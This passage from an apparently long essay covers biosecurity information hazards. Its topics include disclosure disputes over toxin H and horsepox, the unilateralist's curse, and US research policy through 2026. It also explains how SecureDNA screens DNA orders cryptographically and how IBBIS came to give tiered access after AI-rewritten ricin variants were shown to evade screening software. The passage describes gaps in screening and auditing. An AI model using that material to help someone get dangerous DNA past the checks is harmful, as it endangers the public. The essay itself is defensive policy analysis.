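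The dispute also made the experiments famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire in this way, and the board helped create an attention hazard while trying to reduce the danger. If a working system for restricted access had existed before the papers were written, the board could have settled the matter more quietly.

### A withheld toxin and a published virus

In 2013 scientists in California reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. Types A to G were already known, so they called it H, and they reported that the antitoxins for the known types did not neutralise it. Fearing misuse, they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed.

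Other laboratories later obtained the bacterium and tested the toxin. They found that it was a hybrid similar to types A and F and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it, so the main reason for secrecy was mistaken. Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment, and that too much caution can hinder efforts to find out how dangerous something is. They quote a commentary by Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute. Keim called it an ethical imperative to let others counter potential harm, and unethical to hold up competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

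The decision was easier to defend in 2013, when the only test results available suggested that the poison had no treatment. The bigger failure was that no independent laboratory promptly checked those results. If a few had tested samples before the journal made its decision, they would probably have found the error without anyone putting the sequence online.

A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to build horsepox, a virus related to smallpox and thought to be extinct in nature. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper describing the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. Defenders replied that scientists had been building viruses from synthetic DNA for years, so a capable group would learn little from the paper. Two journals rejected it. *PLOS ONE* published it in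 January 2018, after the journal's own committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Later tests showed that the toxin's discoverers had been too cautious in withholding its sequence, but no comparable test can show whether *PLOS ONE* took too great a risk in publishing the paper. Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but that is weak evidence that publishing it was safe, since so few people want to recreate smallpox. Withholding is also easier to correct than publishing, because a journal can release a withheld sequence after a delay but can't take back a published method.

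### Thinking about misuse before the experiment

In all these cases, serious argument started only after the results existed. Lewis and colleagues' first of three recommendations is to anticipate the hazard before anyone does the work. They discuss a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mouse populations and found that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The worry was that a similar change might help smallpox evade its vaccine. Another group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable, so nobody should have attempted the experiment.

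Lewis and colleagues accept that nobody could have predicted many such results, but suggest some ways to judge the risk:

- Information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already widely available.
- If an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous one to publish.
- Information that can replace money, equipment or skill helps attackers who lack those things.
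- A hazard can grow as techniques get cheaper, so reviewers should think about the next few years as well as the present.
- Uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe costs more than overestimating one.

Their second recommendation is to work out how much the information would help good and bad actors. For toxin H, they take the worst case to be a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and lean towards at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst case is a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, so the argument for publishing has to be much stronger. The assessment also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they would probably discover an easy result themselves, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy result may give most of them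 a step they could not manage alone.

The third recommendation is to disclose hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors, for example by checking who gets access or leaving out an explicit account of how someone could misuse a finding. This is hard to apply to H5N1 because Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the bad actors. Publishing the research helps terrorists, but withholding it makes it harder to notice the virus evolving on its own.

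These recommendations improve the discussion but do not guarantee agreement. The NSABB's members read the same papers and heard the same briefings, yet a third of them voted against the majority on Fouchier's paper. Laboratories that apply the recommendations independently also face a problem that better judgement only partly solves.

### One release is enough

Suppose that five groups independently discover the same dangerous fact and that publishing it would be a mistake. Each group thinks carefully but has a 0.1 chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. With ten groups it is 0.65. The chance rises even though each group is just as careful, because the outcome depends on whichever group is most optimistic about the risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

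A binding joint decision greatly changes the result. The table compares three rules for the five groups. The last column covers the opposite case, where publishing would be right and each group has a 0.1 chance of wrongly opposing it.

| Rule | Chance of publishing when it is a mistake | Chance of withholding when it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| A majority decides for all | 0.009 | 0.009 |
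| All five must agree to publish | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Majority voting cuts the risk of a wrong release from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent, even if no one's judgement improves. Requiring unanimity for release would cut the risk further but suppress much useful work. For a fact that could help someone kill millions, a rule closer to unanimity may be justified despite that loss.

The vote has to bind the groups that lose it, because the original problem returns if any group can publish anyway. The groups' errors also have to be independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the same misleading evidence convinces all five groups, the majority's chance of a wrong release rises from 0.9 per cent to about 6 per cent. A committee whose members all hear the same speakers runs this risk, which is why Osterholm's complaint about the March meeting matters.

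None of the decisions described so far was binding in this sense. The NSABB could only advise, and in 2011 the two laboratories and the journals chose to wait for its advice. The horsepox paper is an example of the curse among journals, because two rejections could not stop publication once a third journal accepted it. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, such discretion protects the public only until a less discreet laboratory gets the same result.

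### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government can't easily forbid a scientist to publish, but it funds much of the country's biology research and has attached conditions to that money in several steps.

| Date | Measure | Work covered | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The federal agencies that fund the work |
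| September 2014 | Second dual-use policy | The same experiments and list | A committee at each research institution, then the agency |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of them | A health department panel, if the funding agency refers the project |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | A longer list of pathogens, plus those with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution's committee, then the agency, with further review of the riskiest work |
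| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspend the work until a new policy is ready |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes | The scientist, the institution, the agency and a new central body |

The 2012 policy was released on the first day of the meeting at which the NSABB reversed its position, and it required agencies to check the projects they already funded for worrying research. The 2014 policy made universities responsible for the first review. Later that year, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The government lifted the pause in 2017, when the new framework required a review before funding.

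The 2024 policy merged these rules and relied even more on institutions. COGR, an association of American research universities, told its members that their committees should expect to evaluate substantially more projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed the executive order the day before. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) describes the order as superseding the policy's planned implementation.

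The order required a replacement within 120 days, but the government took more than 14 months. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Work that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research has to go through these steps:

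1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist decides whether the project falls under either definition, dangerous or potentially dangerous, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment so that it can't produce a prohibited result.
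4. A single national board of officials and outside experts makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. Once the work has started, the committee checks it at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The board's role is to confirm that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Reviewers under the 2017 framework could approve such research if the benefits looked large, but the board cannot. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay supporting the policy, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) expects the ban to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

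The new policy formally replaced all the policies from 2012 to 2024, but agencies still had to put it into practice. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy under future changes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was keeping the projects it had identified as potentially dangerous under the 2025 suspension until it set its own requirements.

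### What counts as dangerous

The new policy replaces the old lists of pathogens with a judgement about risk. It prohibits work that has a "substantial risk" of an outcome such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if significant harm to society could follow. Work goes to the national board if relevant experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". If they would consider it possible but highly unlikely, the scientist can go ahead. The policy gives no figures to separate these three levels, and whoever misjudges the level may lose federal funding for up to five years.

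ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a health department web page, presents the policy as a clear standard that replaces complex and subjective ones. Several scientists disagree. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control of this research, but in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article, he warns that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and another of Lewis's co-authors, goes further, describing the policy as meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

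The old lists were easier to apply, but they left out some agents. Horsepox, for example, was not among the 15 listed pathogens and toxins, although the new category of "eradicated or extinct" agents would seem to cover it. A broad definition covers more dangerous experiments but also more harmless ones. Lewis and colleagues argued in 2018 that biology has no clear line between safe and hazardous information, which suggests that any wording will miss some dangerous experiments or include some harmless ones.

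Agencies could still make the broad definition more predictable. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from a US research institute, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for deciding what falls under it. The national board must also publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the reports explain the reasoning in enough detail, scientists will gradually get a set of precedents. But the board can't fully describe its hardest cases without revealing which experiments it considers most dangerous.

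### Who the reviewers work for

A university committee reviews projects that bring the university money and prestige. Its members are often the applicant's colleagues and may want the applicant's goodwill when their own proposals come up. The 2026 policy forbids members to have conflicts of interest with the research under review, but a general interest in the university's success is harder to exclude. The policy also encourages universities to add people from the local community. That would make a committee more independent but would also expose sensitive proposals to more people, so the policy suggests non-disclosure agreements.

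Under the 2017 framework, funding agencies had a similar conflict, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it for outside review. The national board is an improvement because it has to name its members, and because intelligence and law enforcement agencies can give it information that no university has. But it is still a government body reviewing research that the government may want, and agency heads can ask for a faster review of projects critical to national security.

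The board also depends on scientists to identify their own risky projects. Agencies are supposed to catch any that applicants miss, and the board may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project raises no concern. A false statement therefore has at most a one in four chance of being audited in a given year, and the auditor must still detect the falsehood from the paperwork. This is enough to worry a careless applicant, but a malicious one could submit a harmless proposal and do something else in the laboratory, where the controls on rooms and materials would have to stop him.

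NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy on biological hazards in general, would also strengthen the role of institutional biosafety committees. This makes practical sense, because people on site know the laboratory and a national board could never read every proposal in American biology.

### Work outside the rules

The 2026 policy works through federal funding, so it doesn't bind institutions that receive none. The government "strongly encourages" these institutions to follow similar procedures and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. Universities that receive federal money must also look for risky projects funded by others and report them every year, which closes part of this gap. The government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. Zhang noted the same gap for private work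 in the 2024 policy.

A company paid for the horsepox experiment and a Canadian university carried it out, so a ban on US federal funding would not have applied to it. Evans had told the Canadian authorities about his plans, but a WHO committee's report recorded his view that the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of those plans.

The policy also largely exempts computer work. Researchers may design a new form of a pathogen on a computer unless the work involves a foreign entity that the government bars from funding. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. If the main fear is information that could help someone cause mass harm, a detailed design may deserve review before anyone orders the materials to build it.

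Research can also move abroad, and the unilateralist's curse applies to countries as it does to laboratories. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared official documents from ten G20 members with ten components of US practice, including risk assessment, staff training and research review. Nine members had documents comparable to at least one component. For high-risk pathogens and research, only Australia, Canada and China had language comparable to most of the extra US precautions.

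GAO did not assess whether these countries enforced their rules or whether the rules were good. Its comparison is therefore weak evidence about actual safety, but it shows how much the written rules vary. GAO counted 19 countries, plus Taiwan, with laboratories at the highest level of biological containment, and four more countries that were planning or building them. Even the main US safety manual, from which GAO took the ten components, is advisory.

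### Delay and lost defences

Anthony Fauci, who then ran the NIH institute responsible for infectious disease, defended the H5N1 experiments in 2012. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reproduces his argument that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from a laboratory, and that scientists needed such experiments to stay ahead of it. Fauci accepted that researchers had a duty to discuss the public's concerns, but warned that the time this took could delay or even stop important experiments and the publication of valuable results.

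Wain-Hobson calls the claim about staying ahead science fiction. He points out that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. That last point is not quite fair, because monitoring one dangerous virus can be worthwhile even if another causes a pandemic first. But he is right that the benefits were mostly predictions. Scientists who want an exception for risky work should be able to say which vaccine, drug or surveillance programme would use the result, and how.

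The harm from delay is easier to show for work that was never very dangerous. According to Huxiu, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended research was on antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a pathogen. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), specialists warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The Toxin H case gives that warning some support, since secrecy shut out people who might have worked on a treatment.

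Much of this delay comes from suspending projects before the system for reviewing them is ready. The new board is supposed to take 90 days to review an ordinary case and at most 30 to review an urgent one, which most projects could withstand. But by late November 2026, some suspended projects had been waiting for more than a year.

Reviewing proposals early doesn't address unexpected results. The mousepox researchers, for example, did not set out to defeat a vaccine. The 2026 policy requires scientists to stop and report an unexpected dangerous result, and they may be penalised if they fail to recognise one. It does not explicitly protect those who report promptly. A researcher who fears an investigation may prefer to destroy the samples and say nothing, as in the stories after the mousepox paper, and reviewers then won't know that the next laboratory is about to make the same discovery.

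## SecureDNA: a hazard list that its users cannot read

A scientist who accidentally discovers a dangerous genetic sequence can publish it, or can destroy the samples and leave another laboratory to rediscover it. The designers of SecureDNA, a free system for checking orders of synthetic DNA, wanted to let the scientist instead add the sequence to a list of DNA that manufacturers refuse to make. Neither the manufacturers nor their customers could read the list.

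Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it to them. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Someone who has stolen a sequence or found it published still needs to have the DNA made, so a check at this step can prevent harm even after every control on the information has failed.

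The check matters more as DNA gets cheaper. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA's design and test it on real orders. They point out that synthetic DNA cost more than $10 per base pair, or letter of the sequence, in 2002, when scientists first used it to build an infectious virus. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

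### Two secrets to protect

A company that screens an order usually compares it with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. *Securing Global Biotechnology*, an early proposal by SecureDNA's founders, makes two objections to this method. Harmless sequences often resemble dangerous ones, so experts have to examine many matches by hand, and the cost deters some companies from screening at all. The database is also public, so adding a newly discovered threat reveals it to everyone.

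A readable hazard list would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it would show someone looking for a weapon which of the many public virus genomes to consider.

Customers' orders can also be confidential. A drug company's order may reveal what it is developing, and some customers like benchtop machines because their sequences never leave the building. The manufacturer therefore has to find out whether an order matches the hazard list without reading the list or showing the order to whoever keeps the list. An international group of biologists, cryptographers and policy specialists began working on this problem in 2019, and the SecureDNA Foundation, based in Switzerland, launched the system in late 2022.

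### Matching without reading

SecureDNA cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, or windows, because a dangerous gene could be inside a long, otherwise harmless order. An order of 1,000 bases contains 971 windows of 30 bases. The hazard list also consists of windows, taken from the sequences of dangerous organisms and from altered versions of those sequences that would probably still work. The system's designers removed windows that also occur in harmless genes, so that an exact match would usually indicate a hazard.

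Hashing alone would not keep the windows secret. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that looks random and is hard to turn back into the original. The same data always gives the same number, so the company and the keeper of the list could each hash their windows and compare the results. But there are only 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible windows of 30 bases, and far fewer occur in known organisms. Anyone who obtained the hashed list could hash candidates until the numbers matched. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but the company and the keeper would both need the key, and each could use it to work out the other's windows.

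SecureDNA gives the key to neither of them. Separate computers called keyservers apply the key without seeing what they are applying it to:

1. The company's software cuts the order into windows and hashes each one.
2. It blinds each hash, which means disguising it with a random number that only the company knows.
3. Several keyservers each apply their own share of the secret key to the blinded hash and send back the result.
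4. The company's software combines the results and removes the blinding. This leaves the hash transformed by the key.
5. The software sends this number to a database server, which holds the hazard list transformed by the same key. The server replies that the order is accepted, that it deserves an alert, or that the company should deny it.

### An example with small numbers

The arithmetic is easier to follow modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Suppose the hash of a window is 3, the secret key is 7, and the company picks 4 as its blinding exponent.

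| Step | Who does it | Calculation modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind the hash | Company | 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12 |
| Apply the key | Keyservers | 12⁷ = 16 |
| Remove the blinding, with exponent 3 | Company | 16³ = 2 |
| Compare with the list | Database server | 3⁷ = 2, so a hazard with the same hash matches |

Unblinding works because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so raising any of them to the power 12 leaves it unchanged. The exponents 4 and 3 multiply to 12, so they cancel and only the effect of the key remains.

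In the scheme described so far, a single keyserver could hold the whole key, and anyone who broke into it could uncover both the list and the orders. SecureDNA avoids this with secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir, one of the system's designers, published in 1979. For example, the key 7 can be shared between two servers using the line 7 + 5x, with arithmetic modulo 11 because the powers repeat every 11 steps. The line's value is 12 at x = 1 and 17 at x = 2. Dividing these by 11 leaves remainders of 1 and 6, so the first server gets the share 1 and the second gets 6. The key is the line's value at x = 0, which neither server holds.

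The company sends 12 to both servers. The first returns 12¹ = 12 and the second returns 12⁶ = 9. On any straight line, the value at 0 is twice the value at 1 minus the value at 2. Doubling an exponent means squaring, and subtracting one exponent from another means dividing, so the company calculates 12² ÷ 9 = 144 ÷ 9 = 16. A single server with the whole key would have returned the same number, but nobody had to put the key together.

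| Party | What it learned | What it did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| First server | The blinded number 12 and its share, 1 | The hash, the key, or whether the window matched |
| Second server | The blinded number 12 and its share, 6 | The hash, the key, or whether the window matched |
| Company | The servers' answers, the final number 2, and that it matched | The key, or anything else on the list |
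| Database server | The number 2, and that it matched | The window behind the number |

A keyserver cannot work out the hash from the number 12, because any hash in this sequence other than 1 could have produced it with a suitable blinding exponent. One share doesn't reveal the key either, since a line can pass through that point and any possible key. In this toy version, the company could still find the key by trying all 11 possibilities, but the real system uses numbers so large that nobody could try every possibility.

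Baum and colleagues illustrate a design with five keyservers, any three of which can answer, so the system keeps working if two go offline. The servers also replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, without changing what they can do together. A share stolen in January is useless with one stolen in March, so an attacker has to break into three servers before the shares are next replaced. The secret divided among five groups of people lacked this protection because people cannot replace what they remember in this way, so a patient adversary could collect one part at a time over ten years.

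A company still learns from each answer whether one window is on the list. With unlimited queries, a user might rebuild much of the list by trial and error, so the keyservers limit how much each user can submit.

### What the 2024 test measured

Baum and colleagues ran an early version of the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The orders totalled 67 million base pairs, about 6 million of which stored computer data and had no biological function. The system flagged 0.91 per cent of the genes and denied 0.41 per cent, or roughly 600. The researchers investigated the matches by hand and found no random false alarms. None of the data-storage orders triggered an alert.

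The absence of false alarms depends partly on how a false alarm is defined. More than a third of the denied genes came from viruses that were only close relatives of a listed hazard. Nearly all of these viruses can cause disease in people or animals, and Baum and colleagues argue that a laboratory working with them should already have permission. A scientist who couldn't order a gene from one of them might still call the denial a false alarm.

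The orders also came from ordinary customers, so the result shows only how rarely the system would obstruct honest people. To check whether it would miss a dishonest customer's order, the researchers tested sequences from every species on the American and European control lists and that of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. They verified that the system detected all the listed hazards. They also tried some lightly disguised sequences, though a determined adversary would probably disguise them more thoroughly.

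The early version of SecureDNA cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen ten billion base pairs in that time. It returned results faster than most web pages load. The researchers estimated that $50,000 of hardware for the central servers would be enough to screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

A researcher with a good reason to order dangerous DNA, such as developing a vaccine, can ask the institution's biosafety officer for an exemption token. The token is an electronic permit for named organisms or genes, and the officer signs it with a security key. This resembles the two-person rule, except that the officer can approve many future orders at once. Each order that uses the token also triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. These notices may matter more than the approval when the customer is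 an insider, because someone in the position of Bruce Ivins, who was authorised to work with anthrax, would probably get a token easily.

### Who still sees the hazards

Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the full list in readable form. That describes how the system could handle secret hazards, but all the entries in the 2024 version were already public, taken from export-control lists and the scientific literature. Four of the researchers had helped curate the list. Somebody had to choose which organisms and altered versions to include, and the cryptography protects the list only after those choices are made.

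The founders proposed letting authorised experts add a secret hazard to the list without telling anyone else, provided a minimum number of them agreed. Baum and colleagues add that the contributors need not learn of one another's entries. Nobody would then know the whole list, although the experts would know the entries they had approved.

Trust is more concentrated in the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the secret key, issues the certificates that identify legitimate users, and distributes the software. Everyone relies on it not to keep a copy of the key or tamper with an update. The organisations that run the keyservers must not collude. Manufacturers must also be willing to follow the screening result, because most machines will make whatever their owner tells them to.

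### An outside check

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, NDSS computer security conference, February 2026) reported a weakness in how the system authenticates its users, found without breaking the cryptography. The developers adopted the paper's correction in version 1.1.0. They also said that they rely mainly on monitoring to detect and stop abuse, and that keeping the hazard list secret is not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They think secrecy matters mainly for the few hazards that are newly discovered and not yet widely known.

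Sherman and colleagues accepted that the risk was low but still considered the list's secrecy important, and noted that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't need to be secret. They were also wary of relying on monitoring, which is expensive and hard to keep up for years. The FBI kept records of Robert Hanssen's searches but didn't read them, which suggests that this worry is reasonable. Outsiders can read most of SecureDNA's code but not its monitoring software, so they have to rely on the developers' account of how well that software works. The system does best at protecting customers' privacy. Sherman and colleagues judged that blinding protects the orders solidly, even if other parts of the system fail.

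### Whether the list should be hidden

The developers' answer to Sherman and colleagues weakens the case for hiding the whole list. If a virus's genome is in a public database and governments already name the virus in their export controls, hiding its entry adds little protection. Hiding the entry does make it harder to alter a sequence just enough to get past the check. Secrecy is most useful for a hazard that only a few scientists know about, since SecureDNA could block it without drawing attention to it.

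Hidden entries are also the most likely to be wrong, because so few people have examined them. Other laboratories could correct the mistake about botulinum toxin H because they knew the toxin existed and later obtained the bacterium. If the sequence had been a secret entry on a hazard list, they might not have known there was anything to test. Secret entries would also let an expert obstruct a rival's work without defending the decision publicly, although requiring several experts to agree makes this harder.

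Refusing an order could also expose a secret hazard. When SecureDNA denies an order because of a public hazard, it can show the customer which parts matched. Doing the same for a secret hazard would reveal it, and even if SecureDNA gave no explanation, the customer would learn that the order contained something dangerous.

James Diggans and Emily Leproust, of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, have argued for a shared database of risky sequences and how they cause harm. They wanted companies at home and abroad to have access to it, or at least to a screening service built on it. Companies could then continue to judge matches themselves instead of having to accept an answer they cannot check. However, giving more companies access to the database would also increase the number of employees who could leak it.

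Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, would hide more than the list. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) includes "strategic ambiguity" among the group's goals, meaning that policies and disclosures should not let a malicious customer easily identify the companies that might let an order through. This is sensible, but it also shields careless companies from public criticism. A regulator would have to put pressure on them privately, and customers could not easily avoid them.

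Independent testing resolves part of the dispute. A tester can submit known hazards to a screening system and count the misses without reading the list. This can't show whether a secret entry belongs on the list, so a refused customer would also need a way to appeal to a few reviewers allowed to see the entry. Hazards that are already public don't need to be kept secret, and publishing those entries would let far more people find mistakes. The secret part of the list could then be very short.

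### Screening rules in late 2026

For years, companies screened DNA orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agreed to follow a common procedure. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that these members account for 80 per cent of global DNA synthesis. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls voluntary screening largely an honour system, because a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

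In April 2024 the US government made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The executive order that suspended gain-of-function research in May 2025 also told officials to revise or replace this framework. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements:

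- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more bases with a screening system that NIST has verified.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
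- Screening systems must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both suppliers and screening systems by trying to get past them. The voluntary system lacked this independent testing. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but NIST's duties depend on funding.

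Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), welcomed the policy but saw gaps. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, criticised the 50-base threshold, which leaves shorter pieces unchecked. SecureDNA checks pieces as short as 30 bases. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back, but the policy does not require it.

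The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as the rules on dual-use research mostly do. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to accept the cost. Bills in Congress would close this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in its next term.

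Other governments are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

Wider coverage may not be enough if the technology keeps changing. Gammack warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can alter a sequence but keep its dangerous function. Monrad and colleagues report that checking gene-length orders is no longer sufficient on its own, because methods of assembling genomes from short pieces have improved. They add that the growing abilities of AI agents may leave many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. They are working on better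 algorithms and on screening shorter pieces, but they accept that screening might become less robust than they had hoped. They also want a way to pass signs of misuse from across the biology supply chain to the police, since a customer refused by one company can try another.

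## Tiered access to hazardous biological data

Most software for screening DNA orders looks for sequences that resemble known hazards. In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, found that freely available AI tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software no longer detected it. They generated thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin, and when the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and IDT tested their screening software on them, it failed to flag them at both companies. The researchers worked only on computers and judged the proteins by their predicted shape, so they did not show that any of them would be poisonous.

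Screening companies needed the details of this weakness to fix it, but a poisoner could have used the same details to evade the checks. Managed access, which means releasing information only to applicants who meet stated conditions, can help the companies without helping the poisoner. The Microsoft study, known as the Paraphrase Project, led to a working scheme of this kind for one set of data and code. In early 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed controls on a whole class of new data about viruses.

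### Repairs before publication

Horvitz and his colleagues treated the weakness as a "zero-day", the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. People who find one often tell the software's makers privately and publish once a fix is available. Wittmann recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested whether the fixes worked beyond ricin, using altered versions of 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins). Around July 2024, the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and where to get updated software. Horvitz writes in a Microsoft post, *When AI Meets Biology*, that the partners worked in confidence for ten months and delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the fixes.

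*The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the paper that Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that the repairs greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals. That improvement may not last long. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who took part in the study, said its AI tools were already two years old when the paper appeared and that he would like someone to repeat the test every six months.

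According to Wittmann, deciding what to publish took one and a half to two years. Some of the experts the team consulted thought nobody should ever share such information, because misuse could be catastrophic. Others thought it was necessary for building defences. The team withheld the most sensitive details from the manuscript it sent to *Science*, and the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of them. The published paper contains much more than the version the team released in December 2024. The most sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that decides who may have them.

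The NSABB's similar plan for the bird flu papers failed largely because no organisation had the job of holding the withheld details. Horvitz's team worked out the arrangement with IBBIS after peer reviewers asked for the missing information. The team had kept its findings from the public until companies widely adopted the repairs, whereas Fouchier described his at a conference before the NSABB gave any advice. Horvitz believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard.

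### Applying to IBBIS

For each item, the team asked how much publication would help an attacker who already had access to the free AI tools. An item that made little difference could go in the paper. What remained fell into three tiers of increasing hazard: the altered sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught, and the complete code. A researcher who wants any of this goes through these steps:

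1. The researcher sends IBBIS a request that gives their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The checks depend on the tier.
3. If the committee approves, the researcher signs a usage agreement written for the material in question, which includes non-disclosure terms.
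4. IBBIS releases the data or code.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says the designers started from what should exclude an applicant instead of what should admit one. Most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access, and those without an institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites a reply. This is fairer than many similar systems, but the same leniency would help an insider with good credentials. Bruce Ivins, for example, worked at a famous biodefence laboratory and could easily have described a plausible project.

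IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, which might happen once screening software reliably catches the altered sequences. If IBBIS can no longer run the scheme, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, modelled on the funding of a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, to pay for storage and review in perpetuity. Without the endowment and a successor, honest researchers could lose access to the material, or it could pass to someone with no duty to guard it.

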